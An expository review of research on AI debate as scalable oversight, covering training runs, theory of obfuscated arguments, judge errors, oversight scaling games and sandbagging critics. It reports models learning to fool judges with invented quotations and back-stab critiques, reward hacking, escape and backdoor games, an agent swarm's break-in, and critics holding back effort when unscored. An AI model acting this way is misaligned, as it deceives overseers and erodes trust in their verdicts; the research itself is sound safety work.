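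Some of the steadiness may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the usual value to keep the two-player game stable, and they used only half of each batch to train the model to write solutions. After the same number of steps, a debate-trained proposer had therefore had less chance to learn to fool the judge. An RLAIF run at the lower rate would make the comparison fairer. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because the debate-trained proposers also reached a higher peak and behaved differently by the end.

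The team also had players from slightly earlier and later points in training compete against each other. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%. The flat accuracy curve therefore reflects players who had more or less stopped learning, and doesn't show that the judge would stay accurate against players who kept improving.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on only a fifth of the problems. Models trained on the answer key then did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised. For models trained on the judge's verdicts, reward fell less. The researchers infer that fooling a judge generalises more easily than doing mathematics, because a model can exploit the same weakness in the judge on every problem but has to solve each problem separately. If they are right, a few problems on which the judge is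 easily fooled could spoil a whole training run.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. They worry less about wrong answers in mathematics than about what else a model learns when cheating is rewarded. A coding model that earns rewards by altering its tests might come to treat users' intentions in general as obstacles. They hope debate will prevent this by catching the cheating, but the study measured only performance on mathematics and the judge's verdicts, so this hope is untested.

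### The critic learns to fool the judge too

The result depends on a restriction that is not part of the theory of debate. Each run limited the critic's visible text to 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic lost reward for exceeding the limit. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew very long and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The paper concludes that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players.

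Even with the limit, some critics quibbled over wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers, while others pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped. The critics often used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject the solution because of a catastrophic flaw. They frequently conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did so later.

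Most of the critics were prompted to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. But a critic that confirms a correct solution gets almost no reward under the 1 − *r* rule, and the training overrode the prompt. Critics told to present the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

The DeepMind team can tolerate this up to a point because they discard the critic, and unfair attacks force the proposer to write unusually convincing solutions. They are less comfortable with the word limit, because a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, the kind a weak judge most needs help with.

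Their attempt to train a better critic was not very successful. They froze the proposer and used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict, possibly because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. This resembles the finding by Elasky and colleagues that an able critic is of no use to a judge that doesn't check its claims.

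### A weaker judge and players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. RLAIF went wrong much sooner with this judge than with the normal one. AB debate held up better, and ABA, where the proposer can reply, held up best. ABA training with the weakened judge produced a proposer almost as accurate as the one AB debate produced with the normal judge.

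Rebuttals added almost nothing when the debaters were untrained, and they made no difference in training with the normal judge. They seem to become useful when the judge is too weak to check the critic's claim. In AB, which has no rebuttal, critics invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. In ABA, proposers replied with capital letters and accusations of their own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than in AB, and the solutions improved.

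A further experiment tested whether training would overcome an instruction to give wrong answers. At first the proposer complied, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer that had not been given it. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong solution.

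Training with RLAIF also overcame the instruction, so the recovery isn't unique to debate, although debate again reached a higher peak and kept the judge more reliable. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to steer the judge to the wrong verdict. Throughout training, the critic claimed arithmetic errors that didn't exist and the judge kept believing it, but the proposer still improved about as much as usual.

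The experiment is a mild test of the concerns about untrustworthy models, because training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, as it did with the "Honest Broker" prompt. A model that had acquired a hidden aim in earlier training might respond quite differently, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

They also tried some simpler ways to protect the judge. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than RLAIF, apparently because it chose on grounds other than correctness. Making the proposer number its steps lowered the peak and led to a steeper fall. In preliminary tests, debate did no better than RLAIF, and sometimes worse, when draws were allowed or when the critic stayed fixed while the proposer trained.

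### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics under a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate in those experiments too. With the weaker of two judges, its final accuracy was between that of a model trained without a critic and that of one trained on the answer key. But after about 50 training steps in the longer form of the game, the judge began to reject a growing share of correct solutions.

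The critics had learned to condemn every solution, calling even correct ones incomplete, inadequate and not up to the standard of a proof. In the longer game, where the critic speaks twice, it would first agree that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and co-workers call this a back-stab strategy. The critics also fooled a judge as capable as the debaters, though this took longer.

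A proposer can learn from a judge who rejects good work, because this type of training depends on how a solution scores relative to other attempts at the same problem. Suppose 70% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 10% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Only about 36% of the judge's verdicts are correct. But if each accepted solution gets a reward of 1, right solutions average 0.10 and wrong ones 0.02, so training still favours right solutions. A judge who accepted everything would be correct 70% of the time, but the proposer would learn nothing because every solution would get the same reward.

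A developer might tolerate a judge like this for a while if they care only about the proposer, but not if they also want to use the verdicts, for instance to decide which work to accept. The difference between 0.10 and 0.02 is also small enough that the judge can't get much worse before the training signal disappears or reverses.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and co-workers |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
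| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Problems | Competition mathematics, with room to improve | Harder questions from MATH, an older set the debaters had nearly mastered |
| Private reasoning | No limit | At most 768 tokens per turn |
| Critic's visible text | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens per turn |
| Last word | Critic in AB, proposer in ABA | Critic |
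| Proposer's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |
| Judge | Stayed reliable for much longer than under RLAIF | Increasingly rejected correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues' explanation emphasises the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, so Wells and co-workers had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning, and it had little left to learn about either solving or criticising. This explanation makes sense, because a critic with few real errors to find can improve its score only by inventing some.

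The limit on the critic's text may matter at least as much. Wells and co-workers allowed 768 tokens, or about 500 to 600 words, which is several times what the DeepMind critics were allowed. When the DeepMind team removed their limit, their critics also came to dominate the game. The two sets of results therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, a critic rewarded for rejections learned to push for them, and the DeepMind team found a way to contain this. Nobody has yet run the decisive comparison, which would apply the short word limit to the setup used by Wells and co-workers.

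That project was also smaller. The published curves come from one random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such fixes would make the game robust or just lead to subtler tricks.

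### Selection as a cheaper stand-in for training

Training runs are expensive, and outsiders can't train the most capable models at all. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and co-workers at the research group Arcadia Alignment used selection to try to anticipate the effects of training. They had a model write many solutions and kept the ones the judge preferred. This doesn't change the model, but the selected solutions show which way training on the judge's preferences would push it.

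The method, called best-of-*n*, draws *n* solutions from a pool of *N* and keeps the one with the highest score. If we rank the pool from worst to best, the solution with rank *k* survives with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k−1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *k*, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below it. With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is selected about 18% of the time with ten draws, compared with 2% with one. To include a critic, the researchers collect 50 critiques of each solution and select the most damaging in the same way. A solution then scores well only if it withstands strong criticism. Because solutions and critiques are selected separately, the researchers can strengthen one player without changing the other.

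In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the debater and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, was the main judge, on 28 questions covering programming, puzzles and proofs in Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone led to solutions that scored higher but were less often correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. On programming and puzzles, adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further, and debate did better than giving the proposer an equivalent amount of extra thinking. On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and extra thinking worked better than debate.

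Selecting the critic's strongest attacks against the judge made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy compared with simply prompting the critic to attack. A follow-up analysis in the discussion of the study found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique added little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. If this holds up, a developer would do better to use several independent critiques than one very aggressive critic.

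One published example shows how selection can reward the wrong quality. A program used an incorrect formula for the average length of a random walk on a tree, and the formula gave 6 steps for a tree with two leaves attached to a root. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first leaf and then an average of four to reach the other. A weak critique worked through this case and wrongly confirmed the 6. A stronger critique gave the correct answer as 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment present this as a critic successfully computing a counterexample, but the critic was right only that the formula fails, and the judge didn't notice the wrong number. Selecting critiques by the judge's verdict would have favoured this one just as strongly if the program had been correct.

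The result on critics appears to conflict with the DeepMind study, in which debate with a fixed critic did no better than RLAIF, but selection and training put very different pressure on a critic. Selection can only pick from what the model already writes, one question at a time. During training, a proposer faces the same fixed critic on thousands of questions and can learn what that critic always misses. The DeepMind experiment with fewer problems suggests that tricks that work on every question are the easiest for training to find. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that their method can't detect how a trick learned on one question carries over to others.

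They describe success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. That makes selection useful for discarding bad designs, such as the rebuttal on Lean proofs, early. Selection is still expensive. Generating the full set of solutions, critiques and rebuttals took 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question, while Wells and co-workers put the cost of a 100-step training run on their much smaller model at about $250.

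## Why debate may fail as debaters outgrow their judge

Each experiment so far tested particular debaters with a particular judge, so a developer can't use the results alone to predict what will happen with next year's models. To address this, some researchers have proved theorems about what very strong debaters could achieve, and under what assumptions. Others have measured how oversight changes with the models' ability and extrapolated the trend.

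### What the theory promises

Suppose a calculation takes 1,024 steps and the judge has time to check one. Alice states the result, and when Bob disputes it, she also states the intermediate result at the halfway point. If her final result is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, and Bob says which one does. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until, after ten rounds, one step is left for the judge to check. Bob can always steer the debate to a false step if Alice is lying, but there is none to find if she is telling the truth. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one round, so a million steps take about twenty rounds.

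In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved a general result of this kind about which complexity classes a judge can supervise. Complexity classes group problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. When a single model proposes answers, a fast judge can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are fast to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take an extremely long time. In Go, for example, a judge can't tell whether a move is the best one by looking at the board, but once two strong players have played the game out, the judge only has to check the rules and count the score.

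In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how cross-examination extends debate to a still larger class of problems, NEXP. Each debater is copied when it makes a statement, and its opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. This prevents a dishonest debater from leaving a statement vague and later choosing whichever meaning is convenient.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The result depends on several assumptions:

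- Both debaters play perfectly. In the example, Bob has to know which half contains the mistake, however hard that is to work out.
- The question breaks down into steps small enough for the judge to check.
- The judge gets the final step right.
- The debaters really oppose each other and don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

Training also has to produce debaters who play this way, which a safety case for debate must establish separately.

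### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. When the dishonest side found a trick, the researchers changed the rules to stop it. They found no rule that stops obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that reach a false conclusion through a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate.

An argument might have 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because it solved the problem another way, but doesn't know which step is false. A judge who checks one step at random will find the flaw 0.1% of the time. Repeatedly halving the argument no longer helps, because the honest debater has to guess which half to dispute each time. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is one in 1,024, or about 0.1%. To have a 90% chance of finding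 the flaw, the judge would have to check 900 steps.

The judge can't simply side with whoever says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, one debater vouches for it, the other claims it contains an error but can't say where, and almost every step the judge checks will be fine.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater cites a test showing that it does and a proof that the test is reliable. The liar picks a number X and claims that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause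 real trouble, since the honest debater might convince the judge that a proof about the test is much easier to check than a claim about factors. But as far as they could tell, they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they had been studying.

In their method, the debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. Each claim sounds like something an honest debater would say. By the end, the debater either is defending something true or can draw on a collection of false claims that nobody has singled out.

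Honest arguments on the same questions weren't easy to check either. Two of them had about 30 points each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single point to decide for the honest side.

A judge can still rely on an argument if it is short enough to search for errors, or if many of its steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be false. For example, if a false conclusion required 100 wrong steps out of 1,000, a judge who checked 44 steps at random would find a wrong one about 99% of the time.

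The problem probably gets worse as debaters get stronger. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step, because the confidence comes from experience. A model with better concepts than ours would often be in the same position. Its own reasoning might be short, but the argument for a human judge would be long and unlike the way the model thinks, so the model's expertise might not help it find a flaw in that argument.

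### Making honesty affordable

The original theorem lets the honest debater do any amount of calculation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for games that an honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. They treated human judgement as a black box that answers individual questions, and counted how often the judge consults it.

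A game of this kind must be complete and sound. Completeness means that when the right answer is yes, an honest debater arguing for yes convinces the judge with probability at least *c*, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that when the right answer is no, an honest opponent keeps the probability of a yes verdict to at most *s*. If *c* is above one half and *s* is below it, as required, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer.

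The motivating case is a model that drafts a long contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Having experts read every draft in full would be far too expensive. In the debate, one model writes out its reasoning, including what it predicts a person would say wherever human judgement is needed. The other model can check that reasoning and point to a wrong step, and a person then judges only that step. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the contract is. After training, no person takes part, and the developer accepts the first model's output unless the second points out a flaw.

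Competition is essential to this result. Complexity theory has well-known methods that let a weak verifier check the work of a single, much stronger prover. But these methods apply only to problems with exact mathematical definitions, and the main theorems behind them fail when the computation has to query a black box.

In this game, the argument is the record of a calculation that the opponent can repeat, so obfuscation isn't a threat. But the game requires models that can write out all their reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is hard because the version people can check may be far too long for the model to produce, even when a version that another AI could check is short. The debaters would then have to break the problem into parts and expand only some of them, which lets a dishonest debater choose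 parts whose flaw nobody can find.

The same three researchers proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to say which is false. Instead, the prover has to locate an error in the estimates by picking one claim and saying whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate then continues on that claim.

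In the argument with 1,000 steps, an estimator who believes that the conclusion is false, but doesn't know why, can rate each step 99.5% likely to be true. Together, these estimates leave less than a 1% chance that all 1,000 steps are true. To win, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, and hiding the flaw from everyone, including itself, no longer helps.

However, an estimator can treat a *correct* argument with 1,000 steps in the same way. Every step is true, so each estimate of 99.5% is half a percentage point too low, an error too small for a judge to detect. The protocol therefore needs a stability condition, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims not change the probability of the conclusion much. A long argument that needs every step to be true fails this condition badly. An argument that a drug works can meet it if five independent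 trials support the drug and any three would be enough. Lowering the reliability of each trial from 99% to 98% still leaves the conclusion more than 99.99% likely.

Under the stability condition, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. If the condition fails, true claims may lose, which is less harmful than false claims winning when verdicts serve as rewards. But a method that can't accept long chains of reasoning may be of little use for difficult mathematics, unless the debaters can find a more robust argument for the same conclusion.

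### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

These protocols help an honest debater bring a false step to the judge's attention, but the judge still has to recognise it as false. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest AI judge had got wrong. In eleven of the twelve debates about logic puzzles, the judge had reasoned badly, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw. The other twelve were about questions that invite common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. These tasks were probably too short for obfuscated arguments, so the results are not evidence that such arguments are rare.

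Asking a judge the same question several times can remove most random mistakes, but not mistakes the judge makes every time. Suppose a judge always gets the same 1% of small claims wrong. If debates ended on random claims, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But a dishonest debater who knows which claims these are needs only one of them, and can build an argument in which that claim is the false step. The honest debater can then point out the flaw and still lose, because the judge gets that claim wrong.

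Voudouris, Witte and Akata made this argument in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) about recursive debate, in which debaters keep breaking claims into smaller ones. According to Carro and colleagues, the three showed that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also warned that adding jurors will not help if the jurors share a bias, because the majority will preserve it. In the training experiments, models have already learned to exploit judges' weaknesses.

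Using diverse judges could help a lot in the example with the 1% blind spot. A single judge would be wrong on 10,000 claims in every million. If three judges have unrelated blind spots of that size, the majority will be wrong on only about 300, and with five judges, on about ten. But a debater who can choose among a million claims would still have those ten or so to use against the five judges.

Unrelated blind spots may be hard to find, at least among AI judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested language models on judging whether answers were correct, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time. That was only 0.06 points better than the best single judge, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. For *K* judges with the same error rate *ε* and an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, the paper gives the variance of the jury's error as proportional to

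ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten judges reduce the variance as much as 1.8 independent judges would, and a hundred judges only as much as two. Choosing judges whose mistakes don't overlap might work better, but this requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong, and that information isn't available once the system is in use.

In Carro's jury experiments, larger panels of identical models did no better, which fits the warning about shared bias. The experiments don't show how a diverse jury would do against a determined liar, because the researchers assigned each debater its statement, while a real adversary could look for statements that fool the jury.

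People may not notice when someone exploits their mistakes. Liu and colleagues read 194 judges' explanations of their verdicts in manipulated debates. Only 13 judges alluded to a bias, and eight of them had sided with the manipulated argument anyway.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, sets out what a safety argument would need to prove about such errors. A protocol can average out random noise in people's answers by asking enough times, but it must also remain safe when people are systematically wrong, up to some limit ε. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone would choose ε. This is a serious difficulty because nobody can mark people's answers to the questions where their error rate would be most useful to know.

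### How much the judge has to read

Even a reliable judge has limited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) that a judge must read in the question and transcript to reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly.

Their main technique resembles the contract example. Take a calculation made up of *s* simple logic operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob points to one result that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the disputed result and its two inputs, which takes three more. The debate query complexity is therefore at most

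log₂ s + 3

For a million operations, this comes to 23 bits. Alice's part of the transcript is a million bits long, but the judge can ignore almost all of it.

The paper's main theorem extends this to essentially everything that debate can settle with a fast judge. The number of bits the judge reads grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input size. If all *n* bits of the input matter to the answer, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and letting the judge choose bits at random lowers that minimum by at most about three bits.

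For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 queries, regardless of how complex the problem is. This is slightly too low, because 20 is the minimum for a problem in which every bit matters. The guaranteed maximum depends on how much work it takes to check the original debate. If checking an input of *n* bits takes *n*² operations, the formula gives 43 bits, and for *n*³ it gives 63. These numbers are still tiny, so it remains true that human time need not grow much with the problem.

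It is much less clear that the result applies to people judging language models. The theorem assumes a judge who follows a fixed procedure and debaters with unlimited computing power, who could easily find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The open problems listed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues include how debate works with debaters who have limited computing power, with a language model as judge, or on questions about human values, and whether debates between real models show the same scaling. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) addresses one of these gaps, the role of human judgement, by treating that judgement as a black box that answers yes or no and looking for protocols that consult it as little as possible.

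Because the judge reads so little, each judgement also matters more. In the game with the logic operations, one mistake about the disputed result is enough to reverse the verdict. A developer who saves human time this way should probably use some of it to have several people judge the same step.

### Four oversight games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tries to measure how oversight changes as the gap between overseer and overseen grows. It treats oversight as a contest between a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. The researchers had many pairs of models play each game and gave every model two Elo ratings, one for each role. In this rating system, which comes from chess, the Guard's chance of winning is

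p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where *E_G* and *E_H* are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. A Guard with an equal rating wins half the time. One that is 100 points behind wins 36% of the time, one that is 200 points behind 24%, and one that is 400 points behind 9%.

The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off when there is nothing left to learn. A simple counting game showed this pattern. They went on to study four games that are closer to real oversight:

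- Mafia: five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players.
- Debate: a judge decides between two debaters over three rounds, without access to any source text.
- Backdoor Code: one model hides a malfunction in a program and another inspects the program.
- Wargames: an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

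The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseen model is 400 points stronger than its overseer in general ability, and how skill in each role changes as models become more capable.

| Game | Success at a 400-point gap | Overseer's skill | Overseen model's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Rises, more steeply | Rises |
| Debate | 51.7% | Rises | Roughly flat |
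| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Rises | Roughly flat |

These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks the next, and so on. The researchers choose the number of steps that gives the best overall chance of success. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 73% of the time. The estimated success rates generally fall as the gap widens further.

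Debate appears to do far better than the other games mostly because of how the games are scored. According to the paper, a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random players almost never win the other games. So at a 400-point gap, the judge in a debate is barely better than a coin toss, and debate comes last when each game is measured against random play.

The 400-point figures are also extrapolations. The tested models had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so the largest gap between them was 274 points. The researchers extended their fitted lines beyond that range and assumed that skill doesn't level off.

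Within the tested range, the results for debate are more encouraging. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at winning wrong verdicts. The researchers expected this because the debaters oppose each other, so greater skill helps both sides. The results suggest that a weak judge is a greater danger to debate than strong debaters are. But the evidence comes from 20 questions in each of four question sets, and in one set the judge's ability made little difference either.

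### Gradual or sudden failure

The scaling study predicts a gradual decline because it combines straight lines with a smooth curve, which rules out a sudden collapse. A developer could still see a sharp drop, because models improve in jumps. If a new model is 200 points stronger than the last one and all of that gain becomes skill at evading oversight, an overseer that was evenly matched with the last one would go from winning half the time to winning about a quarter.

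The theoretical failures look less gradual. For a given type of problem, the honest debater may be able to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument up to a certain length, but not beyond it. A test that mixes many types of problem would still show a gradual decline, because the debater would lose this ability on one type after another. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions another possible threshold. Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 that debate usefully strengthens a judge only if the judge already has a certain minimum ability.

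Training can also produce abrupt failures, because tricks that fool the judge on one problem tend to work on others. The 2026 debate runs with a weakened judge give some evidence for gradual failure. Kenton and colleagues let the proposer reply to the critic in these runs, and found that the weakened judge's reliability started lower than the normal judge's did without a reply, but fell at about the same rate. They compared only two strengths of one judge, on mathematics problems.

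The four games provide little evidence about any of these mechanisms. The researchers prompted the models to deceive but did not train them to beat a particular overseer. The debates were short, so a liar had little room to hide a flaw among hundreds of steps. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but those backdoors were no harder to detect. That might well change if the models were trained against the inspector. A better test would keep the judge fixed, use increasingly strong debaters, and plant single flaws in arguments of increasing length. Researchers would also have to report the results separately for each type of problem.

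## From test questions to work that has no answer key

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the research organisation METR investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files. METR's small team had other AI models read this material, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Nobody had a list of what the agents had really done, and at the end the team still had doubts about whether the models had described the material truthfully.

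This looks like a good use for debate. One model could describe what the agents did and another could attack the description. But every accuracy figure for debate comes from questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Developers who use debate on questions nobody can answer yet have to assume that it works about as well there, and they can't check this by counting correct verdicts.

In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman hoped to trace every answer that people rely on back to something a person fully understands. If that were possible, each debate would justify its own verdict, and past test scores would hardly matter. Most current experiments produce a verdict from an AI judge whose error rate was measured on other questions, which is a weaker justification.

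### What has to stay the same

*Writeup*, an early account of debate experiments with people, explains why researchers use stand-ins. If non-experts can get helpful answers out of human experts, developers may be able to use similar methods to train models on work that people can't evaluate. If non-experts can't, training models with superhuman expertise will probably be difficult too. The second inference seems safer, because a method that fails under favourable conditions is unlikely to work under harder ones, while a success may depend on something in the test that real work lacks.

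The type of task is one such thing. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a field witness-admitting if wrong answers come with witnesses, meaning evidence of an error that someone can check by looking at a small part of the answer. An input on which a program fails is a witness, and so is a counterexample to one step of a proof. But a report that recommends candidate molecules may be wrong because it gives a weak study too much weight, and then there may be no single line that shows the error.

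In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call work that is hard to supervise "fuzzy tasks". They argue that research on making AI systems safe contains many such tasks, and that AI agents doing this research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if no agent intended to deceive anyone. A good debate score on programming problems is therefore weak evidence of how well debate would work on research plans.

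Some questions have an answer key in principle, but it is dangerous to obtain. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. The most direct way to learn whether a model would misuse access to a power grid is to give it that access. A trial in a simulated grid is safer, but it doesn't show whether the model would behave the same way in a real one.

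The judge also has to behave as it did in the test. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on some of the model pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, suggests that judges need more ability in some fields than in others before they start checking arguments instead of summarising them. A judge that works through examples in programming might just repeat the critic in protein chemistry.

A judge that behaves the same way can still get worse results if the critic gets worse. For the larger Qwen pair, the post reports that the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identifies, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. For the gpt-oss pair, the figures were 0.90 and 0.56. Critics probably make more mistakes on hard questions, so the difficulty of the questions may explain some of the drop. If we take the Qwen figures at face value, a critic that is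 right 90% of the time gives the judge an overall recall of about 0.83, which falls to about 0.71 if the same critic is right only 60% of the time on unfamiliar work.

### A debater that holds back

Models may also argue less well than they could. If a model argues half-heartedly for the false answer in a test, the judge can reject it more easily, and debate looks more reliable than it is. If a critic argues as well as it can in the test but fails to point out flaws in real work, the developer will trust verdicts that are no longer reliable.

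This is hard to notice without an answer key. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 answers in a test are wrong. With the critic's help, the judge rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, or 275 in total. The developer then moves to real work, and the judge rejects only 95 of the next 1,000 answers. The drop has at least two possible explanations.

| Explanation | Wrong answers | Share of them rejected | Total rejected | Wrong answers among those accepted |
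|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer has improved | 60 | 80% | 95 | 12 of 905 (1%) |
| The critic is holding back | 300 | 20% | 95 | 240 of 905 (27%) |

The developer sees 95 rejections in both cases. In the first, the accepted work is excellent, and in the second, more than a quarter of it is wrong. Reading the debates may not show which case it is, because a critic who agrees with a good answer can write the same thing as one who has chosen to ignore a flaw.

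The debate game's opposed rewards are supposed to prevent this, since a critic that stays silent loses reward. But rewards influence a model only through training. A critic that has learned to tell tests from real use, and that shares an aim with the proposer, might argue hard only when it expects someone to score the result. This is especially worrying if the critic is a copy of the proposer, as in most of the experiments.

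The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discusses a related test, called a trustedness evaluation, which measures whether a model is *capable* of faking good behaviour during training and testing and then acting unsafely in use. If a model can't do this, its effort in a debate test is much better evidence of its effort elsewhere. If it can, developers would need some other reason to believe that it argues as well on real work as it did in the test.

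### Grading answers without a key

Marro and colleagues use criticism differently, to rank models on questions that people can no longer write or mark. Instead of using an answer key, they count an answer as correct if no critic can establish a specific error in it, and they call such answers critique-resilient. Whether an answer meets this standard depends on who the critics are, who settles disputes and how much time everyone has.

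The models take turns writing questions and answering them. In the procedure below, model A is the author and critic, and model B is the proposer.

1. A writes a question and its own answer. Every other model looks for faults in both, and one established fault is enough to discard the question.
2. B answers the question. If it can't, A wins.
3. A either accepts B's answer, in which case B wins, or makes a specific criticism. It may claim that the answer contains an error or that it leaves out too much for anyone to check.
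4. A and B debate the criticism for up to five turns each, and either may concede early.
5. The other models vote on whether the criticism is valid. If they all agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise it goes to a person, who rules on that one criticism and not on the whole answer.

The experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each area. The four strongest succeeded in every area, while GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight. This left 1,897 pairings of a question with a model that had to answer it. The models failed to answer in 78 of these, and critics accepted 1,201 answers and objected to the other 618. The AI judges unanimously upheld 566 objections and unanimously rejected ten, so people had to rule on only about forty. They also settled 16 disputes about models' answers to their own questions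 and one about whether a question was well posed.

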